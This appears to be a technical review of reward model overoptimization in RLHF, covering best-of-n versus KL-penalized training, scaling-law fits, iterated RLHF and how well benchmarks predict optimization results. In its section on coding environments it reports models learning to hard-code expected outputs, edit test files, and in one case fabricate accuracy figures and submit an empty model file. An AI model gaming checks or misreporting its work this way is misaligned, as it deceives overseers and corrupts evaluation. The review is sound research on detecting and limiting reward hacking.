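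The normal curve also describes many of these distributions poorly. On competition mathematics problems answered by Pythia-12B, scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B passed a normality test for 41% of the right-answer distributions but only 9% of the wrong-answer distributions. Allowing the curve to be skewed raised the second figure to 41%. With large samples, such tests can reject a curve over small departures, but n* depends on the extreme tail, where a small departure can matter a great deal. The formula, applied to the GSM8K figures, gives an n* of about 20 for both RAMO and RM-RB2, and more than a billion for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

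Measured accuracy is more reassuring than the 71% figure. With each of four reward models, accuracy over the whole collection rose at every doubling from n = 32 to n = 8,192. For example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. These results are still consistent with the theory, since many of the predicted crossings may lie beyond n = 8,192, and gains on some problems can hide losses on others.

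Among the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% at n = 32 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. These cases were chosen because they show hacking, so their accuracy was bound to decline, and the size of the drop is little evidence of how common hacking is. Also, 8,192 draws from a stored pool of 10,000 will include the pool's highest-scoring answer more than half the time. At the largest budgets, the result for a given problem may therefore depend on one answer, which is weak evidence about the tail it came from.

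All of these measurements come from verifiable problems, where a checker can mark each answer right or wrong independently of its score. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers graded quality and so could apply to advice or creative writing, but they tested it only in simulation. To test whether a reward model's scores are noisier for poor advice than for good advice, an auditor would need independent quality ratings for many responses to the same prompt, including some of the highest-scoring ones.

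## How reinforcement learning leaves the distribution that was audited

Best-of-n selects only from the base policy's responses, so an auditor with a large enough sample from that policy would see everything best-of-n could select. Reinforcement learning samples from the base policy only in its first round. Each later round samples from a policy that training has already changed, so responses that were once too rare to see can become common over several rounds.

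Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus for each of three habits, such as flattering the user, and each habit appears independently in 1% of the base policy's responses. All three appear together in one response in a million. An audit of 10,000 responses would include about 100 examples of each habit and about three responses with two of them, but almost certainly none with all three. Best-of-1,000 sampling would return a response with all three on only about one prompt in 1,000.

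Reinforcement learning can reinforce each habit separately, so it doesn't have to find the full combination by chance. Its first 1,000 responses contain about ten examples of each habit, and once training has made each appear in half of the responses, one response in eight has all three. The auditor could have predicted the combination's score by adding up the bonuses for its parts, but only if the bonuses don't interact, and the audit contains no evidence about whether they do.

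The stages are essential, though, because if the reward model gave a bonus only for the complete combination, training would have nothing to reinforce until the policy sampled a complete example.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. For a given prompt, the policy that does this best has a simple form:

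π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of response y, r(y) is that response's score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The exponential can turn a very rare response into the usual one. Suppose all ordinary responses score 0 and a worthless response with a base probability of one in a million scores 10.

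| Penalty weight β | Boost relative to ordinary responses | Share of the best policy's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

A response with base probability p makes up half of the output when its lead equals β ln(1/p), which happens here at β = 0.72. The change is abrupt. If a developer halved β from 2 to 1, about one output in 50 would be the worthless response, and if they halved it again, almost every output would be.

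Best-of-n sampling makes a response at most n times as likely, no matter how far its reward exceeds that of other responses. With a KL penalty, the increase in likelihood depends on the size of that gap, so heavy-tailed reward errors can do much more damage than under best-of-n.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a training run may never reach. A response can affect training only after some version of the policy has produced it.

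### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of overoptimization. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold reward relative to the base policy's average. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

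Two curves fitted the results well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with coefficients a and b that differ between the two methods, the gold reward is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The slope for reinforcement learning is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1, where the gold reward is b e^(a/b − 1).

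The same formulas show when further optimization has erased all the gains. Best-of-n returns to the base policy's level at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL. If the peak is at 4 nats, where n is about 150, the return comes at 16 nats, where n is about 24 million, and few developers would ever draw that many samples. For reinforcement learning, the return comes at e (about 2.7) times the peak's d. In the runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore be back at the base policy's level after about 2,700, so it is much easier to lose all the gains with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

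Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted their results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The 60-fold increase in n extended d by only 30%, but advance predictions like this are rare in the field. The reinforcement learning formula had no such test. Gao and colleagues checked that fits to the early part of a run extended to later parts, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. They also say that this formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

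Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size of reward model, and only b changed, falling as the reward model grew. This makes early results a poor guide to late ones. Suppose a = 1 for two reward models, with b = 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other. At 1 nat, both give a gold reward of exactly 1. The first peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold reward of 1.36, and the second at 20 nats with 1.79. (Reward models with similar loss on held-out pairs did tend to reach similar gold rewards, although Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak.)

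"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the b term mainly to responses moving outside the distribution on which the reward model was trained. This is plausible given the curves, but the paper didn't test it directly. Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the paper warns that the curves may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

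"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the base policy. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would, though the paper cautions that this may depend on training settings.

The averages are smooth, but scores on single prompts are not. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, the selected answer at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold reward model scored the pothole answer above the correct one, so gold reward is not the same as correctness, although it is a fixed target for measuring overoptimization.

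### Why 30 nats does not mean 30 trillion samples

By the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, best-of-n reaches 30 nats when n is about 3 × 10¹³. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the formula as an upper bound on the divergence, so reaching 30 nats takes at least that many draws per prompt. No auditor can sample the base policy that many times, but reinforcement learning can move a policy by 30 nats in an ordinary run.

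A reinforcement learning run that reaches a KL divergence of 30 nats has not necessarily searched as hard as best-of-n sampling with 30 trillion draws. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a policy's choice of each token shifts by an average of 0.1 nats, a 300-token response has a divergence of 30 nats, and a mild change in vocabulary could account for all of it. Best-of-n, by contrast, changes the distribution only through the ranking of scores. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while some small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour a great deal but add little KL.

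In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence, but the two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward is therefore an imperfect scale for comparing the two methods, but a better one than KL.

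A divergence of 30 nats means that the trained policy's responses are typically about 10¹³ times as likely as they were under the base policy. An auditor won't find those exact responses in a sample from the base policy, but almost any long response is unlikely to appear twice word for word. The divergence therefore doesn't show whether the trained policy is producing new kinds of response or new wordings of familiar ones.

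### Reweighting a fixed pool of responses

The newer *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends Gao and colleagues' curves to the amount of preference data. It assumes that true rewards under the base policy are normal with standard deviation σ. Any policy within K nats of the base policy can then gain at most σ√(2K) in average true reward, however good its reward model is. With M comparisons, the gain is also at most about σ√(2 ln M), apart from a term for how many responses are relevant to each prompt. The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of whichever is smaller, K or ln M. The paper recommends increasing K in proportion to ln M, because a larger K risks overoptimization and a smaller one misses achievable improvement.

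In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). For that proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for slow growth, which is what matters in practice, is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 25%.

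These experiments imitated reinforcement learning without training a policy, by reweighting 8,192 stored base responses for each prompt by e^(r/β). This is a clean test of the formula for the best penalized policy, but every response in the pool came from the base policy. The divergence can't exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, and a combination like the three habits above would almost never be in the pool. The results describe the tail that sampling would show, but don't establish what happens when training creates new responses. The paper lists policy training as future work.

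### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the formula for the best penalized policy to ask which errors matter most. They assume that true rewards and proxy scores under the base policy are both uniform between 0 and 1, and that equally good responses always get equal scores. In terms of the calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward at score quantile u, their theorem is

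expected true reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × e^(u/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)) du

This has the same form as the best-of-n identity, with an exponential weight in place of n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence depends only on β, not on which responses the reward model misjudges. For small β, the divergence is about ln(1/β) − 1, compared with about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, so under these assumptions a β of 0.01 has roughly the same effect as best-of-100. The formula also holds when equally good responses get different scores, because Q(u) is an average.

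The table applies the theorem to four reward models. The first three are types that Zhang and colleagues consider. The fourth is an added example in which the worst 1% of responses score higher than all the others.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | True reward at β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | At β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) | As β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 99% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
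| Worst 90% in reverse order | 19% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Worst 1% placed at the top | 98% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The third reward model puts four out of five pairs in the wrong order but still supports near-perfect optimization, because it ranks the best responses in the right order and above all the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking excellent responses accurately is enough to guide training.

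The fourth row shows that "high-reward" has to refer to the reward model's scores. The model in that row ranks the best 99% of responses perfectly, so it would pass a test of telling excellent responses from good ones. It fails because bad responses score above those 99%. Confusing excellent responses with very good ones does comparatively little harm because the policy still ends up with a very good response, as the second row shows.

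Their experiments use *rubrics*, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each response. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt, then refined it by identifying what distinguished two strong responses. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from a wider set of models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics, then used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. They measured the rubrics' rank accuracy separately on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (the high-reward region) and pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base before this training (the low-reward region).

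| Rubric refined with | Accuracy, high-reward | Accuracy, low-reward | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
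| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

(Accuracies below 50% don't mean worse than guessing, because ties count as errors.)

Compared with one good pair, one great pair gave lower accuracy on low-reward responses and higher accuracy on high-reward ones, and the trained policy won more often in all three domains. But in the last two rows, diversity lowered high-reward accuracy and raised low-reward accuracy, and the win rates rose again. Across the five rubrics, both accuracies had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the win rates. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so several of these differences could be chance. The experiments support the theory but don't clearly distinguish it from the simpler view that better rubrics are better everywhere.

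Longer training runs in health and finance also support this. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates peaked early and fell quickly. With rubrics refined on several diverse pairs, win rates held up much longer, although overoptimization eventually appeared. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, which may bias the win rates in the method's favor. But scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

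### Collecting new preferences as the policy moves

When the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution, a natural remedy is *iterated* RLHF, in which developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds adds b d ln k to the final gold reward. The second round adds 0.69 b d, the third 0.41 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d.

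In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, gold reward collapsed and fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

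Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Some of that benefit comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first round's, which suggests that it helps to train on outputs the policy has produced.

Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy instead, an overoptimized policy was hard to repair, and its mean gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Gao and colleagues based their prediction on the assumption that distances add up. Restarting, the most successful variant, doesn't satisfy that assumption, so the diminishing returns agree with the prediction only loosely.

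Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing mean proxy and gold rewards misses discrepancies in the long tail, where they affect optimization most. They therefore compare the whole distributions of scores, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). After rescaling both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they compute

MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy′) + average k(gold, gold′) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

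The function k is 1 when two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are identical, the three terms cancel. The MMD, computed every 300 steps on responses to 2,000 unseen instructions, fell at first, then rose again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

The MMD compares distributions of scores and ignores which response got which score, so it could be zero even if the proxy gave its highest scores to the responses with the lowest gold scores. It also isn't especially sensitive to tails. If two distributions agree except for a share ε of the scores, MMD² is at most 2ε², which is 0.0002 when 1% of the scores differ, on a scale that runs up to 2. It detects the problem during training because Wolf and colleagues compute it on the current policy's responses, where formerly rare responses have become common. An average over the trained policy's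 output can reveal a problem in the tail of the base policy's distribution, but only after the training has happened.

### How training multiplies a rare exploit

Coding tasks show this multiplication most clearly because programs can check for exploits directly. In the following experiments, the rewards come from tests and other programmed checks rather than a learned reward model. The experiments are therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning does with an available exploit, but not about how often learned reward models contain one.

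GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, draws a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's mean. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds through an exploit and the rest fail, its reward is √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations above the mean. If half the group succeeds, each successful response's reward is only 1 standard deviation above the mean. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't solve legitimately.

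In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of small Qwen3 models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the loophole. A higher rate of hacking before training didn't necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Onset tended to come earlier with larger groups of responses, as one would expect, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Training on easy problems first also made onset earlier, perhaps because the hard problems left for the end produced few honest successes.

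In one of their environments, wrong solutions that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at the start of training. Solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first but came to dominate. An auditor who ranked the exploits by their frequency in the base policy would have underestimated the importance of hard-coding.

Deng and colleagues could still predict onset with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. On eight unseen training set-ups, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 24%, because onset varied so much from run to run. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards.

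A model that almost never cheats before reinforcement learning may or may not learn to cheat during it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and the file that tests the answers, which the models could edit. When eight off-the-shelf models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. All of these models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. During training, two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their responses, while Llama3.1-8B did not learn to cheat.

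The best-known figures for large models come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gives AI agents multi-step data and programming tasks that offer shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one case, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model, but it read the program that checked submissions, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

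The two rates come from separately trained models, not from one model before and after reinforcement learning. Both models started from the same pretrained base, but DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 mainly on example responses and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base, so V3's low rate may partly reflect its fine-tuning. Thaman calls the comparison observational, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive evidence from one model family. V3 had the lower rate in all four task families, but the rates for each family are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes in the paper's main text. Ten instances of six steps give 60 observations per family, so a single exploit would be 1.7%, yet V3's rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%.

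On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. An audit on the standard tasks would have underestimated how often both models exploit the shortcuts on harder ones, by a larger factor for V3.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that training a policy against a learned reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking, with worse performance on complex reasoning tasks.

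## How well accuracy benchmarks have predicted the results of optimization

A developer choosing a reward model usually starts with benchmark scores, most of which are some form of rank accuracy averaged over a fixed test set. Several groups have tested whether these scores predict the results of optimization by optimizing policies against a range of reward models and comparing the outcomes with the scores. On the whole, accuracy predicted best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results much less reliably.

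Most of these studies measured policy quality at a single stopping point, and few measured overoptimization. A reward model can produce a good policy at that point and still cause a steep decline if optimization continues, so a high correlation between accuracy and quality at the stopping point doesn't show that accuracy predicts when true reward will start to fall.

### Best-of-n

Early support for average statistics came from Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that reward models with similar loss on held-out pairs reach similar gold rewards. They checked this for best-of-n at n = 1,000, and expected it to hold whether a low loss came from more parameters or more data. Their set-up favoured average statistics because the same gold reward model supplied all the labels and judged the results.

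Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test at a smaller search budget in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects that include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions. Most items offer one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%. For each prompt in seven standard tests, they also drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. They then measured the quality of the responses that each of 113 reward models ranked highest. Benchmark scores and these best-of-16 results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship.

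This is strong evidence that an average can predict best-of-16 results, but it reveals little about rare faults. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change a best-of-16 result by at most 1.6% of the range of true reward. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that picking among 16 responses hardly distinguished the reward models.

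Benchmarks from 2026 report similar results in narrower fields. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogues, had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. Its p-values imply a sample of only nine reward models, which is too few to show that either benchmark predicts better. The best-of-n results were also scored by the selected responses' similarity to a counsellor's reference responses, which is a weak measure of quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual preferences, reports significantly higher correlations with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

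### Reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2 scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against each of 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. The table groups the reward models by origin. "Same lineage" means the reward model started from a Tulu 3 8B model, as the policy did.

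| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

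The benchmark correctly identified the three reward models with deliberately bad labels as poor choices, but it did not help distinguish among the nine in the first row. Eight of those scored between 55.5 and 68.5 and led to policies within 1.2 points of each other. The ninth scored 49.8 and led to a policy that was just as good. The best policy came from the reward model that scored 55.5. There may have been little left to gain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 60.3 with the same preference data.

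The correlation between the benchmark and the PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are in the sample. Across all 17, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72, but without the single worst reward model it drops to 0.21. The same omission lowers the benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 results only from 0.91 to 0.87. The Spearman correlation, which a single extreme case can't dominate, is close to zero for the PPO results even with all 17.

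Most surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row of the table had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet PPO against them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues call these models "off-policy" because they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and not from the policy's own lineage, although the term usually describes responses that come from a different policy. Both lineages descend from the same Llama base model. The third row shows that training prompts also mattered, but less.

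The best-of-16 responses came from the same model that PPO started from, so the three reward models could pick out that model's better responses, at least on the best-of-16 tests. Their failure in PPO probably involves responses that became common only during training, or the way PPO uses the size of the scores. An audit of the starting policy's responses might miss either problem. Malik and colleagues do not report how proxy reward changed, so we can't tell from the results whether the cause was reward hacking or slow learning. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the published reward model.

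Wen, Lou and colleagues found a smaller gap between best-of-n and PPO in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each with a different share of the training labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold standard itself. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

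This positive correlation is stronger than Wen and colleagues suggest by calling it weak, particularly for best-of-n. But the 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent tests. The ten models also differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. Accuracy measures this difference well, but published reward models differ in many other ways.

Accuracy was a weaker predictor in a 2026 test with more varied reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the increase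 in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts and against the same ArmoRM scores that defined success, which should have made it easier for accuracy to predict the results.

Since errors on low-scoring responses have little effect on training, they also tried a *harm-aware* accuracy, which doesn't count a ranking mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. This usually improved the correlation and led to better choices of reward model, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

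*R-Align* (2026) also found accuracy to be a weak predictor. It studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and the accuracy of their verdicts had a consistently low correlation with policies' performance after RLHF. A score that also considers whether the reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may fail on new responses where that reason supports the wrong verdict. The better score is still computed on a fixed test set, so what an audit measures can matter as much as whether it takes an average.

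### Which average to use

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared how well twelve reward model metrics predicted the results of training. Seven metrics used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. The other five used problems with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. To measure the results of training, the researchers had nine popular reward models each choose preferred and rejected responses from 16 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written for each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a policy on each reward model's choices with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in comparisons of these policies and three untrained baselines.

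Simple rank accuracy on the human votes was the best of the twelve predictors. Metrics that compared the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the human ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy does better because it checks individual pairs, while a ranking of whole models hides many separate mistakes.

The three metrics taken from best-of-n curves up to n = 32 also predicted the outcome less well. One was the true score at n = 32, which falls if the reward model has already led to overoptimization. This is weak evidence against using such curves as an audit, because the policies had little opportunity to overoptimize. In this experiment, DPO learned only from responses that the starting policy had written. Frick and colleagues think these metrics may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

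They also tested whether a reward model's score in its weakest categories matters more than its average. They scored each reward model on six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, and combined the results at different quantiles, where quantile 0 is the worst category and quantile 1 is the best. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles predicted the outcome better, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. They argue that this is because training can exploit a weakness in any category.

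With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.96, so the advantage of low quantiles could be due to chance. Reporting the worst category is still a sensible precaution and takes little extra work. But a category score is an average over ordinary responses, so it can show that a reward model is poor at coding but not that its top-scoring responses are bad in every subject.

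The benchmark and the outcome were also unusually well matched. Chatbot Arena supplied the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final judgements. RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left a narrow range of scores to compare. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than the untrained Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

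Wen and colleagues tested whether the choice of test pairs changes how well accuracy predicts optimization results. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model made no consistent difference. The quality of the paired responses mattered more. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when they compared very good responses with middling ones. The PPO finding fits the idea that stronger optimization depends on higher-scoring responses. Expected calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right, barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

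### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be almost useless for reinforcement learning. Suppose a good response scores 0.501 and a bad one 0.500. Best-of-n will choose the good one every time. But policy-gradient training changes probabilities in proportion to how far each score is from the average, so the updates are a thousand times smaller than they would be with scores of 1 and 0. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, even unlimited training would raise the odds of the good response by a factor of only e^(0.001/0.05), or about 1.02.

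Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores among the current policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1/∛(variance), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts, so cutting it by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good response.

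Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly but give nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against six reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made the sixth by compressing the true reward so that its scores barely differed but kept the same ranking. They put all six on a common scale so that their variances could be compared.

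| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

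The negative figures are largely due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The other five rank in exactly the same order by accuracy on the policy's own responses as by variance, so their effects on learning speed can't be separated. Accuracy can also mislead when it is measured on responses from another source. Of the five, the reward model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy had the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses. Wen and colleagues may have seen no such effect because their reward models differed in label noise and not in the source of their training responses.

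When a reward model's scores vary too little, true reward rises slowly, and a developer can try rescaling the scores or training for longer. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which longer training makes the responses worse. Accuracy matters more for hacking, and Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to it. In their experiments, reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause hacking.

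A test with four public reward models shows why variance alone isn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise to match. Which reward model gave the highest true reward depended on the starting policy.

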